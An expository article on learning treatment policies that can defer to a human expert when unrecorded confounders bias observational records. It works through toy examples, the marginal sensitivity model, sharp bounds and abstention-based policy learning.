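# Policy learning with deferral under hidden confounding: when a model should act and when it should ask an expert

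## Learning from past decisions when some reasons were not recorded

Policy learning is the part of machine learning and statistics that deals with rules for choosing actions, such as which patients should get a drug or which loan applicants should get credit. These rules are usually learned from records of what people decided in the past and what happened afterwards. A policy with deferral can also leave a decision to a human expert, as before, instead of recommending an action.

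The main difficulty is that the decision-maker may have acted on information that was never recorded. Suppose two patients have the same age, blood pressure and laboratory results, but one is chatting with the nurse and the other is grey and cannot finish a sentence. The doctor gives a stronger drug only to the second patient, and nobody records these differences in the charts. A program that later learns from the charts will treat the patients as identical and attribute any difference in their outcomes to the drug. The drug will then look worse than it is if the doctor gave it to sicker patients, or better if she was good at picking the patients it would help. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) mentions a physician who considers a patient's lifestyle or state of mind, and a customer service agent who hears emotion in a caller's voice but has no field in the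 computer system to record it.

A hidden confounder, written U, is an unrecorded factor that affected both the expert's choice and the outcome. A doctor's bad mood may change what she prescribes, but it is not a confounder if it has no other effect on how her patients fare. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) point out in *When to Act and When to Ask* that the expert typically has access to the hidden confounder even though the model does not. Hidden confounding therefore makes the records less reliable to learn from and is also a reason to keep asking the expert.

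There is good evidence that doctors use facts of this kind. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding into 669 groups, using the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of who needs hospital care. No algorithm using only those inputs could tell the patients in a group apart, yet physicians' decisions to admit or discharge them still tended to track which ones had an adverse event. Because most groups held only a handful of people, the result applies to physicians on average and cannot show which patients most need a physician's review.

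*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a formal test a year earlier. The test pairs patients whose recorded inputs are the same or nearly so, randomly swaps the physicians' decisions within each pair, and repeats this many times. If the physicians had used only the recorded inputs, their real decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the shuffled ones, but they fitted clearly better. Yet the risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, so an expert can know something the algorithm lacks and still decide worse overall. Both studies used only nine inputs, a small part of a patient's chart, so some of the other information the physicians used may have been on file elsewhere.

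### Potential outcomes and unconfoundedness

A denotes the treatment (1 if the patient gets it, 0 if not), X the recorded covariates, and Y the outcome, with higher values better. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome they would have with treatment, and Y(0), the outcome they would have without it. The chart shows only the one that matches the treatment given. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. A test at the end gives the student's score under that programme, but the score they would have had under the other can't be observed.

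Averages over many people are more promising to estimate than individual outcomes. The conditional average potential outcome (CAPO), E[Y(a) | X=x], is the mean of Y(a), the outcome under action a, among people with covariates x. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the CAPO under treatment minus the CAPO without it. A policy with deferral takes the covariates and returns 1 (treat), 0 (don't treat) or "ask the expert". Its policy value is the mean outcome if it were applied to everyone, with the expert choosing the action in deferred cases.

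To estimate CAPOs from charts, an analyst needs to know something about how patients came to be treated. The propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) introduced in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, is the probability of treatment given the recorded covariates, e(x) = P(A=1 | X=x). A fuller version, e(x,u), also conditions on the hidden confounder u. An analyst can estimate e(x) from the charts but not e(x,u), because the charts don't record u.

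Analysts usually assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same x, who got the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Rosenbaum and Rubin combined this with overlap, the requirement that e(x) lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that each kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. When both hold, the mean outcome of treated patients with covariates x equals the CAPO under treatment, and likewise for the untreated. A properly run randomized trial satisfies both by design. Ordinary records are not guaranteed to satisfy them, and Rosenbaum and Rubin note that the recorded covariates "may not include all covariates used to make treatment assignments".

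### The same patients under two experts

Gao and Yin illustrate what goes wrong with an example small enough to work by hand. The signs are reversed here so that a higher outcome is better. All patients have the same recorded covariates, so no model can tell them apart. They differ only in U, which is 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. The informed expert can see U and mostly acts on it. The coin-flip expert, added here for comparison, treats patients at random.

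| Patients | Share | Outcome if treated | Outcome if untreated | Informed expert treats | Coin-flip expert treats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 50% | 2 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| U = 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 20% | 50% |

Treating everyone gives an average outcome of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0, and treating no one gives 0.5, so the true CATE is 0.5. Someone who saw U and always chose the better action would average 1.5.

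Suppose the informed expert sees 100 patients. She treats 40 with U=1, who each score 2, and 10 with U=0, who each score 0. She leaves untreated 10 with U=1, who each score 0, and 40 with U=0, who each score 1. The total is 120, a mean of 1.2. She errs with one patient in five, so the mean is well short of 1.5, but it is higher than any rule that ignores U would achieve.

An analyst who has only the doctor's charts and assumes unconfoundedness compares the two groups. The 50 treated patients average 80/50 = 1.6, and the 50 untreated patients average 40/50 = 0.8. (Gao and Yin's formula for the second figure has a sign error and would give 0.2. The correct value is 0.8, because each group holds half the patients and the two means must average to the doctor's 1.2.) Both figures are too high because the doctor gave each treatment mainly to the patients it suited.

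The coin-flip expert treats 25 patients of each kind. His treated patients average 1.0 and his untreated patients average 0.5. Both averages are exactly right, but his overall mean is a poor 0.75.

| Decision rule | True value | Estimate from the informed expert's charts | Estimate from the coin-flip expert's charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Treat no one | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
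| Leave it to the informed expert | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| Leave it to the coin-flip expert | 0.75 | none | 0.75 |

The swapping test from Alur and colleagues would not distinguish the expert worth keeping, whose charts are misleading, from the useless one, whose charts are sound. Treated patients do better than untreated ones under either expert because the treatment works on average, and a test for any link between decision and outcome would detect that link in both sets of charts. Triage avoids this problem because the physician's decision there is a judgment about how ill the patient already is.

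### Why more charts do not help

The standard error of the treated group's mean is about 0.11 with 100 of the informed expert's patients and about 0.001 with a million. As the number of patients grows, the estimate converges to 1.6, although the true value is 1.0.

The reason lies in how a CAPO splits. The mean of Y(1) over everybody is a weighted average over those who got the treatment and those who did not:

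E[Y(1) | x] = e(x) · E[Y(1) | A=1, x] + (1 − e(x)) · E[Y(1) | A=0, x]

For the informed expert's patients, the mean outcome if everyone were treated is 1.0 = 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4. Half the patients were treated, and they averaged 1.6. With enough charts, we can estimate both of these numbers as precisely as we like. The 0.4 is what her untreated patients would have averaged under treatment, which no chart records. Assuming unconfoundedness amounts to using 1.6 in place of 0.4. Holland also distinguishes the mean of Y(1) among the treated from its mean over the whole population. The two need not be equal, but random assignment makes them so.

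The charts cannot reveal that the assumption is false. Imagine a second hospital where the doctors really do flip coins to decide who gets the drug. There, the drug gives 80% of patients an outcome of 2 and the rest 0, while without it 80% have an outcome of 1 and the rest 0. Out of 100 charts, 40 show a treated patient with a 2, 10 a treated patient with a 0, 40 an untreated patient with a 1 and 10 an untreated patient with a 0. The informed expert in the first hospital produces exactly the same charts. Yet compared with leaving the doctors in charge, treating everyone would raise the average outcome by 0.4 in the second hospital, to 1.6, and lower it by 0.2 in the first. In econometric terms, the data do not point identify the value of treating everyone, meaning that they do not fix it exactly. With a further assumption about the strength of the confounding, they may partially identify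 it, meaning that they confine it to a range.

In the running example, the bias inflates the treatment effect from 0.5 to 0.8 but does not change its sign. Bias can also reverse the sign. *Should They Shoot?* (Verronneau, Ortiz-Angel and Perchet, 2026) studies when a footballer should shoot, a decision that depends on factors missing from tracking data, such as what the player can see. In the paper's simulation, a hidden factor raises both the chance that the player shoots and the chance that a shot goes in, so standard estimators all learn the true effect plus the same selection bias. In game states where shots were rare, shooting was the better choice in only 5% of cases, but DragonNet, a neural network that estimates outcomes and propensities together, got the sign of the effect wrong in 87%. In one setting, it recommended shooting in 99% of all states.

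In 22,507 real match decisions, players shot 31.4% of the time, while DragonNet recommended shooting 81.8% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence than the simulation because nobody knows the right decisions in real matches, and part of the gap may come from a scarcity of comparable shots, an overlap problem that more data would ease. Verronneau and colleagues say more data would not solve the confounding, because two standard estimators of policy value, inverse propensity weighting and its doubly robust refinement, fail to identify the causal value "even asymptotically", meaning with unlimited data.

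*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) includes a second simulation that keeps the sample size at 12,000 and increases only the strength of the hidden confounder. When there was no hidden confounding, rules that assume there is none agreed with the true best policy in roughly 78 to 93% of cases. Their agreement fell rapidly as the confounder grew stronger.

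When a patient near death moves to comfort care, doctors withdraw treatment, and the chart may show the withdrawal without the reason. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that a policy trained on such records may learn to recommend withdrawal for patients who should continue treatment.

### Asking is measurable, acting is not

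This bias does not affect the estimated value of deferring. If the model defers to the expert on every patient with covariates x, and she decides as she did before, the mean outcome will be E[Y | X=x], the average over her charts for such patients. That average involves no propensity score and no unseen potential outcome. What she saw at the bedside and how much she relied on it do not matter, because she will have the same kind of information about future patients. In the running example, the average is 1.2 in both hospitals, since their charts are identical. The data therefore point identify the value of deferring but not the value of acting, which was 1.0 in one hospital and 1.6 in the other.

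Ghoummaid and Shalit list this condition on the expert among the limits of their method, because a doctor who knows that a model has already handled the easy cases may not behave as she did before.

The lopsidedness shows in the formula that Gao and Yin set out to optimize. Let φ(x) be the probability of sending a patient to the expert, C(x) the cost of her time in units of the outcome, and π(a | x) the probability that the model picks action a. Converted to higher-is-better, and without a normalizing factor whose expected value is 1, the value of the team is

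E[ φ(X) · (Y − C(X)) ] + E[ (1 − φ(X)) · Y · π(A | X) / π₀(A | X,U) ]

The first term uses recorded outcomes as they are. The second reweights them, with π₀(A | X,U) in the denominator of the weight. This is the probability that the expert would take the action she took, given everything she knew. With the right weights, the estimate is correct. In the informed expert's charts, the 40 treated patients with U=1 each get a weight of 1/0.8, and the 10 treated patients with U=0 score 0, so the total is 40 × 2 / 0.8 = 100, or 1.0 per patient. But the charts only allow us to estimate a propensity of 0.5, which gives 1.6 again. Most methods for this problem start by limiting how far the estimated propensity can differ from the true one, usually with the marginal sensitivity model.

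Suppose for a moment that somebody did know the true weights. Gao and Yin's Theorem 3 then gives the exact condition for deferring. They state it for risk, where lower is better. With the inequality turned round, the system should send a patient with covariates x to the expert when

E[Y | X=x] − C(x) > the mean of E[Y(a) | X=x] over the actions a that π picks.

If π is the best rule based on X, the right-hand side is simply the larger of the two CAPOs. The proof takes one step. For each x the team's value is a mixture of the two sides with weights φ(x) and 1 − φ(x), so the best φ(x) puts all the weight on the larger. (That presumes a router free to choose separately for every x. A simple one, such as a logistic function of the covariates, may not be able to follow the boundary.)

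In the running example, the best rule based on X is to treat everyone, which is worth 1.0. The informed expert is worth 1.2, so the system should defer to her as long as her time costs less than 0.2 per patient. It should never defer to the coin-flip expert, even if deferral is free. An expert who uses U may also not be worth deferring to. If she treats 60% of patients with U=1 and 40% of those with U=0, she achieves only 0.9. To do better than treating everyone, she would have to treat more than two thirds of the first group and less than one third of the second. The emergency physicians may well have had useful information that the score lacked and still had a worse overall record.

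An analyst who assumes unconfoundedness will always miss all this, because the expert's mean outcome at x is an average of her treated and untreated patients' means, weighted by e(x) and 1 − e(x). An average cannot exceed the larger of the two means, so the treatment with the higher recorded mean will look at least as good as the expert at every x, in any dataset. In the example, the mistake also grows with her skill: treating everyone appears to beat the coin-flip expert by 0.25 (1.0 against 0.75) and the informed expert by 0.4 (1.6 against 1.2).

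If unconfoundedness holds, the conclusion is correct, and an expert can beat the model only where the model is too simple to express the best rule or has estimated it badly. Gao and Yin contrast this with hidden confounding. In earlier work on deferral that assumed unconfoundedness, a human partner helped mainly because the model was too simple. Under hidden confounding, the benefit comes from U, and even a perfect model of the recorded data would not remove it.

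Theorem 3 defines the boundary but does not provide a way to find it. Any hospital could compute the average on the left-hand side from data it already has, but the right-hand side depends on the conditional average potential outcomes (CAPOs), which the charts do not determine.

### When the right answer is on file

Deferral is easier in classification, where most of the research on it began. The task there is to label each case correctly, such as deciding whether a post contains hateful language, and the training data include the correct label for every case. Researchers can therefore measure how often the model and the expert are right on the same posts, and send each kind of post to whichever does better on it. The standard assumption is still that both the correct labels and the experts' answers are available. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026),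 for example, lists as a limitation that its analysis needs labeled training examples with observed expert outputs.

Treatment records do not show which of the two treatments would have been better for a patient, which is the correct label, because finding it would take both potential outcomes. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a lender that offers each customer one interest rate. It records the profit or loss at that rate but cannot observe the result at the rates it did not offer. The expert's choice also cannot be checked the way a moderator's verdict on a post can, because the doctor's decision determines which of the patient's two outcomes occurs, while the moderator's verdict does not change whether the post is hateful. Ghoummaid and Shalit, who adapt the training loss of a classification method,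 therefore have to replace the missing label with estimated upper and lower limits on what each treatment would have done.

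## How far unrecorded factors can shift an estimate

For each treatment, one number is missing from the charts. For treating everyone, it is the mean outcome that the untreated patients would have had with the drug, which was 0.4 in the informed expert's hospital and 1.6 in the second. We can bound this number without assuming anything about how the doctor chose. If outcomes run from 0 to 2, the missing mean lies between 0 and 2. The treated half of the patients had a mean outcome of 1.6, so the value of treating everyone lies between 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8. The same method puts the value of treating no one between 0.4 and 1.4. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) traces bounds of this kind to work by Manski and Robins around 1990.

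These ranges are too wide to choose a treatment. Subtracting one from the other puts the effect of the drug between −0.6 and 1.4, a range as wide as the whole outcome scale. The width is the same for any data, because Y(1) is unknown for a share 1 − e(x) of patients and Y(0) for a share e(x), and these shares add up to one. The range also always includes zero when both treatments share the same scale, because the untreated patients might all have scored 0 with the drug and the treated patients 2 without it, or the reverse. Even the coin-flip expert's charts, which are sound, give a range from −0.75 to 1.25. The comparison with the informed expert is also inconclusive, because that expert's 1.2 lies well inside the range from 0.8 to 1.8.

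### The marginal sensitivity model

To get further, the analyst has to assume something about how strongly the hidden factor drove the choice of treatment. Statisticians first argued this way about smoking. Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Nobody had measured such a predisposition, but Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that it would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). Few people believed that a gene could have such a strong effect.

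The marginal sensitivity model (MSM), from Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, puts a limit on the odds of treatment. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 and a 20% chance means odds of 1/4. The model assumes that some hidden U, together with X, accounts for all the confounding, and that for every patient

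1/Λ ≤ [e(x,u) / (1 − e(x,u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

In words, someone who knew only the chart and then learned U would revise the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ. With Λ = 1 the model reduces to unconfoundedness, and as Λ grows without limit it stops restricting the propensity at all. The model places no restriction on how U affects the outcome, and U can bundle together any number of factors. (Tan's own version has the potential outcome in the place of U, which leads to the same bounds.)

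Rosenbaum had published a similar model in 1987. It limits the ratio of the odds for two patients with the same chart, whereas Tan's compares each patient with the average for that chart. The informed expert's patients have odds of 4 if U=1 and 1/4 if U=0, and the average odds are 1. The smallest limit that fits her is therefore Λ=4 in Tan's model and Γ=16 in Rosenbaum's. Zhao and colleagues showed that, in general, the smallest Λ lies between √Γ and Γ, where Γ is the smallest Rosenbaum limit. Anyone who takes a value from one literature needs to convert it before using it in the other.

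A finite Λ also implies a minimum amount of chance in each decision. With e(x) = 0.5 and Λ = 4, the true odds lie between 1/4 and 4, so every patient had at least a 20% chance of either treatment, whatever the doctor saw. The informed expert behaves like a doctor who follows her own judgment in 60% of cases and flips a coin in the other 40%. Patients she thinks should have the drug get it 60 + 20 = 80% of the time, and the others get it 20% of the time. No finite Λ would fit a doctor who treated every patient with U=1 and nobody with U=0.

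"Chance" here means anything unrelated to the patient's potential outcomes, which can include a doctor's bad mood. The amount of chance that a given Λ implies depends on e(x). If doctors treat only 10% of patients with a certain chart, Λ = 4 allows the true probability of treatment to be as low as 2.7% or as high as 31%.

### Deriving the sharp bounds

Because some chance remained, every kind of patient who went untreated also appears among the treated. An analyst who knew the right weights could therefore make the treated patients stand in for the untreated ones:

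E[Y(1) | A=0, x] = E[λ · Y | A=1, x]

The weight λ is the reciprocal of the ratio in Tan's inequality, so treated patients who were unlikely to get the drug count for more. In the informed expert's charts, a treated patient with U=1 has a weight of 1/4, and one with U=0 has a weight of 4. The reweighted mean is (40 × 1/4 × 2 + 10 × 4 × 0) / 50 = 0.4, which is the number missing from the charts.

Without U, the analyst doesn't know the weights but does know that each λ lies between 1/Λ and Λ, because the ratio it inverts has the same limits. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) expresses these limits through the inverse propensity 1/e(x,u), which equals 1 + λ(1 − e(x))/e(x). The 1 counts the treated patient herself, and the second term is her share of the untreated patients. With e(x) = 0.5 and Λ = 4, the inverse propensity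 lies between 1.25 and 5, whereas an analyst who assumes unconfoundedness would use 2.

Second, the weights λ must average to one among the treated patients with chart x, because reweighting changes the mix of patients but their shares must still add up to 100%. In the example, 50 treated patients stand in for 50 untreated ones, so their weights must total 50.

The upper bound is the largest mean that satisfies both conditions. To reach it, the analyst gives the best outcomes the full weight Λ and all the others the minimum, 1/Λ. Any other choice leaves room to move some weight from a worse outcome to a better one, which would raise the mean. Only the position of the cut is left to find. If a share p of the treated patients gets the weight Λ, the average is one when

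pΛ + (1 − p)/Λ = 1, which gives p = 1/(1 + Λ)

The cut for the upper bound therefore falls at the Λ/(1 + Λ) quantile of the treated patients' outcomes. At Λ = 4, the best fifth of outcomes get a weight of 4 and the rest get a weight of 1/4. For the lower bound, the worst fifth get the weight of 4 instead.

The upper bound on the blank can also be written without any weights:

(1/Λ) × (mean of all treated) + (1 − 1/Λ) × (mean of the top 1/(1 + Λ) of them)

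*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) uses this mixture of an ordinary mean and a tail mean to bound differences in survival after treatment.

Dorn and Guo proved that the resulting range is sharp. For every value inside it, there is a possible population with a hidden confounder that satisfies the limit Λ and would produce exactly the same charts. They also showed that the worst case for one treatment and the best case for the other can occur in the same population. Subtracting one treatment's range from the other's therefore gives a sharp range for the effect.

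### The two experts at Λ = 4

Of the informed expert's 50 treated patients, 40 scored 2 and 10 scored 0. For the upper bound, ten of the 2s get a weight of 4, and the other thirty 2s and the ten 0s get a weight of 1/4. The weighted mean is (10 × 4 × 2 + 30 × 1/4 × 2) / 50 = 1.9. For the lower bound, the ten 0s get a weight of 4 and the forty 2s a weight of 1/4, which gives 0.4. Averaging each of these with the observed 1.6 puts the value of treating everyone between 1.0 and 1.75.

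Her untreated patients' scores follow the same pattern but are all halved, so the range for treating no one is 0.5 to 0.875. The same steps apply to the coin-flip expert's charts, which have 25 patients at each score.

| Charts and assumption | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed expert, no assumption | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.4 to 1.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 |
| Informed expert, Λ = 4 | 1.0 to 1.75 | 0.5 to 0.875 | 0.125 to 1.25 |
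| Coin-flip expert, no assumption | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 1.25 | −0.75 to 1.25 |
| Coin-flip expert, Λ = 4 | 0.625 to 1.375 | 0.3125 to 0.6875 | −0.0625 to 1.0625 |
| True value | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Λ = 4 is exactly right for the informed expert. The true values, 1.0 and 0.5, are at the bottom of their ranges because she sorted patients as strongly as Λ = 4 permits, always in the direction that makes both treatments look better than they are. The second hospital's 1.6 must also lie inside the range because the charts are the same. The range for the effect now excludes zero, so the analyst can conclude that treating everyone is better than treating no one, but not whether it is better than the expert's 1.2.

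For the coin-flip expert, the right value of Λ is 1, which would give exactly 1.0 and 0.5. Λ = 4 is too high: the ranges still contain the true values, but the analyst can no longer tell whether the drug helps.

### Why the weights have to average to one

Limiting only the individual weights simplifies the calculation but can make the range of estimates too wide. Zhao and colleagues take this approach, letting each patient's inverse propensity take any permitted value and dividing by the total weight at the end. For the coin-flip expert's treated patients, the estimate is largest when all 25 of the 2s get a weight of 5 and all 25 of the 0s get a weight of 1.25, which gives 250 / 156.25 = 1.6. Swapping the weights gives the smallest estimate, 0.4. Both lie outside the range from 0.5 to 1.5 that needed no assumption, because the weights add up to 156.25 although the hospital saw only 100 patients.

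When charts differ, the requirement has to hold separately for every x. Dorn and Guo give an example in which half the patients with any covariate value get the treatment. With Λ = 2, the limits on the odds alone would permit a true propensity of 1/3 for everyone with x below zero and 2/3 for everyone else. But then two thirds of the patients with positive x would have got the treatment, when only half did. The sharp range for the treated mean in this example is about −0.27 to 0.27. The looser method, which ignores such contradictions, widens it by at least a factor of √(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of the covariate, so the range grows without limit as the variance increases.

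Tan noticed that a continuous covariate implies infinitely many of these requirements and imposed a finite selection of them. Dorn and Guo later showed that one is enough for each bound, provided it involves the outcome quantile at which the weights switch. An analyst has to estimate that quantile from the data. In large samples, a poor estimate makes the bounds too wide rather than too narrow, at least for continuous outcomes.

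Deferral methods need the bounds at each x, not only on average. Ghoummaid and Shalit estimate them with the B-Learner. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also builds its training target from sharp bounds.

### Choosing Λ

Tan describes two ways to use the bounds. An analyst can report the smallest Λ at which the conclusion changes, or decide which values of Λ are plausible and report the range of estimates they allow.

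His own application was right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to monitor it. The data covered 5,735 critically ill patients with 75 recorded covariates each. If there were no hidden confounding, 64.0% of patients would survive for 30 days with the procedure and 69.2% without it. At Λ = 1.2, the ranges are 60.8 to 66.9% with the procedure and 67.2 to 70.9% without it, so they do not quite overlap. At Λ = 1.5 they do. The apparent harm could then come entirely from doctors choosing sicker patients, if a sicker patient's odds of getting the procedure were 2.25 times those of a healthier patient with the same recorded covariates. That is fairly modest selection for an intensive care unit, where doctors can see a good deal that the 75 covariates miss.

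A high threshold is not evidence that the records are sound. In the running example, the informed expert's misleading charts favour the drug over no drug for every Λ below 9, while the coin-flip expert's accurate charts do so only below 3. Dorn and Guo's formula for normally distributed outcomes helps explain why. A conclusion withstands more confounding when the apparent effect is large and outcomes vary little within each treatment group. The informed expert produced both conditions by giving each treatment mostly to the patients it suited.

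Choosing a plausible Λ is harder. Tan warns that this can be "enormously difficult", because the meaning of Λ depends on which covariates the analysis already includes. A hidden factor may matter a great deal when the chart includes only age and sex, but add almost nothing once the chart also includes laboratory results.

The usual remedy is to compare the hidden factor with recorded ones, which statisticians call calibration or benchmarking. The analyst takes one recorded covariate, holds the others fixed, and finds the largest factor by which changing it can change the odds of treatment. Repeating this for every covariate identifies the most influential one. McClean and colleagues build the comparison into the model itself, so that the analyst assumes that hidden confounding is at most some multiple of the measured kind. Suppose the most influential covariate is age, and the odds of treatment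 are up to three times as high at one age as at another. With a multiple of 1, the hidden factor can also change the odds by a factor of three. With a multiple of 2 it can change them by a factor of nine, because the multiple applies to the logarithm of the odds. (These factors compare two patients with each other, as in Rosenbaum's model, so the corresponding Λ may be smaller.)

The multiple is easier to discuss with a doctor than Λ is, because she can at least think about a question like "Could you have been acting on something twice as important as age?" The comparison has several weak points, most of which McClean and colleagues acknowledge. If two covariates carry much the same information, dropping either one changes little and both look unimportant, so it may be better to drop them as a group. The strength of measured confounding is itself an estimate, and allowing for its uncertainty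 can make a conclusion look either more or less secure. An analyst can also choose covariates that make a finding look robust.

The missing covariates also need not resemble the recorded ones. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, as Zhao and colleagues recount, a large randomized trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. The likely reason for the conflict is that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with, and the observational studies had not fully adjusted for these differences.

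The data cannot confirm any choice of Λ. The smallest correct value is 4 in the first hospital and 1 in the second, even though their charts are the same. In the running example, calibration is impossible because all the patients have the same covariates. Evidence about Λ has to come from another source, such as a randomized trial.

### Other ways to limit hidden confounding

Some recent work tries to do without a parameter like Λ. In *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung and Kang (2026) use the fact that the treated patients are part of the whole population, so if they make up a large part of it, the distribution of Y(1) among them cannot be very far from its distribution among everyone. They show that the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is at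 most 1 − e(x). They derive similar limits for other measures of distance and turn them into ranges for the CAPO. They assume that each treatment has some chance of being chosen at every x, and that the same outcomes are possible among the treated as in the whole population.

Assuming so little leaves a wide range. In the informed expert's charts, 80% of treated patients scored 2. The total variation limit is 0.5, so from 30% to 100% of all patients might score 2 with the drug, and the value of treating everyone lies between 0.6 and 2.0. This is wider than the range with no assumption, which was 0.8 to 1.8. Other distances cannot improve on the no-assumption range either, because all these limits follow from the same split into treated and untreated patients. Jung and Kang present their intervals as suitable for outcomes with no upper limit. In that case the untreated patients' missing outcomes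 could be arbitrarily large, so a finite interval requires some further restriction.

Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, replace Λ with the number of hidden types of patient. They assume that U takes finitely many values and that outcomes are normally distributed, with a mean that depends on type and treatment. The outcomes in each treatment group are then a mixture of bell curves, which standard methods can separate. But the data do not show which curves in the treated and untreated groups belong to the same type.

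The same reasoning applies to the running example, although it has no bell curves. Suppose there are exactly two types. The patients who score 2 with the drug are either those who score 0 without it or those who score 1 without it. The effect can therefore only be 0.5, under the first pairing, or 0.8, under the second, and these are the true effects in the two hospitals.

Jun and Zincenko found a similar pattern in a well-known job training dataset. A standard regression gave a coefficient of about 0.07. Assuming two hidden types, the effect was either 0.28 or 0.56. With three or more, the range of possible effects was as wide as a version of Manski's bounds. The data were compatible with two, three or four types, so narrowing the effect to 0.28 or 0.56 requires some other reason to believe there are exactly two.

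*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) considers treatments that come in doses. It gives an example of two systems that produce identical records, although a dose of zero is the best choice in one and the worst in the other. To narrow the possibilities, Zhang assumes that outcomes lie in a known range, and that each hidden type's mean outcome and the probability density of receiving a dose both change only gradually with the dose. The resulting CAPO bounds are sharp and cover even doses that nobody in the records received, where the marginal sensitivity model has no data to reweight. The analyst must specify two constants in advance, one limiting how fast the mean outcome can change and the other limiting how fast the density can change.

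## Deferring when the sign of the effect is uncertain

The simplest way to turn CATE bounds into a policy is to act only when the bounds show which treatment is better. The model recommends treatment if the whole interval lies above zero, recommends no treatment if it lies below zero, and defers to the expert if it contains zero. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) proposed deferring on this basis.

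Let Y⁺(x,a) and Y⁻(x,a) be the upper and lower bounds on the CAPO under action a. Ghoummaid and Shalit, who use the rule as a baseline for their own method, write it as

- treat if Y⁻(x,1) − Y⁺(x,0) > 0
- don't treat if Y⁺(x,1) − Y⁻(x,0) < 0
- ask the expert otherwise.

The model recommends treatment only if the worst case for treatment beats the best case for no treatment. If Λ is large enough and the bounds are accurate, every recommendation is the better option on average for people with the same covariates, though the expert might still have achieved a better outcome.

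For Jesson and colleagues, deferral can mean consulting an expert, but also falling back on a safe default treatment, collecting data on similar people, or recording more about the patient.

### Uncertainty that shrinks with data and uncertainty that does not

An interval can contain zero because the sample is small or because the confounding might be strong. Jesson and colleagues distinguish three reasons a dataset may be inadequate for estimating a treatment's effect on a patient: it may contain nobody like her, it may contain similar people who all received the same treatment, or there may be a hidden confounder. More data usually helps with the first two problems, unless doctors never give such patients the other treatment, but it does not help with hidden confounding.

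Their method puts all three into one interval. They train an ensemble of neural networks, each of which estimates the propensity score and the distribution of outcomes, and so produces its own CATE interval for a given Λ. The networks tend to agree about patients who resemble many others in the data and to disagree about unusual ones. The final interval runs from two standard deviations below the average lower bound to two standard deviations above the average upper bound. As data accumulate, the standard deviations shrink towards zero and leave the interval that Λ alone implies. (The paper calls the limit Γ but uses Tan's model, so its values need no conversion.)

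Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study sampling uncertainty by itself. They assume unconfoundedness and let a policy abstain, in which case it earns

(Y(1) + Y(0))/2 + p

The value of abstaining is the value of choosing a treatment by coin flip, plus a small bonus p. If the two treatments differ by less than 2p on average, abstaining scores higher than either.

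The algorithm starts from a fixed class of policies, such as all decision trees of depth three, and splits the data in half. On the first half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value and keeps every other policy whose estimate is too close to the highest to rule out at that sample size. It turns each of these policies into a candidate that acts where it agrees with the top policy and abstains where it disagrees. On the second half, it picks the candidate with the highest estimated value, including the bonus. The model therefore abstains on patients for whom two plausible policies conflict, and the algorithm never has to estimate the CATE.

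Sawarni and colleagues measure success by regret, which is the value of the best always-acting policy in the class minus the value of the learned policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

(d · log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p · n · κ²)

Here n is the number of records, d measures the complexity of the policy class, and κ is a lower limit on the probability of either treatment. Ignoring the logarithm, ten times as many records reduce this bound to a tenth. Without the bonus, the bound is proportional to 1/√n, so ten times as many records reduce it only to about a third. The difference comes from patients whose treatment effect is close to zero. Finding the sign of such a small effect takes a lot of data, and with the bonus the model doesn't need to find it.

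The faster rate therefore depends on a reward the analyst chooses. An actual expert might be worth much more than a coin flip plus p, or less. Sawarni and colleagues justify the bonus by supposing that outcomes may drift by up to α after the data are collected. In the worst case, committing to a treatment then lowers the value by α and flipping a coin lowers it by α/2, so maximizing the worst-case value is equivalent to scoring abstentions with p = α/2.

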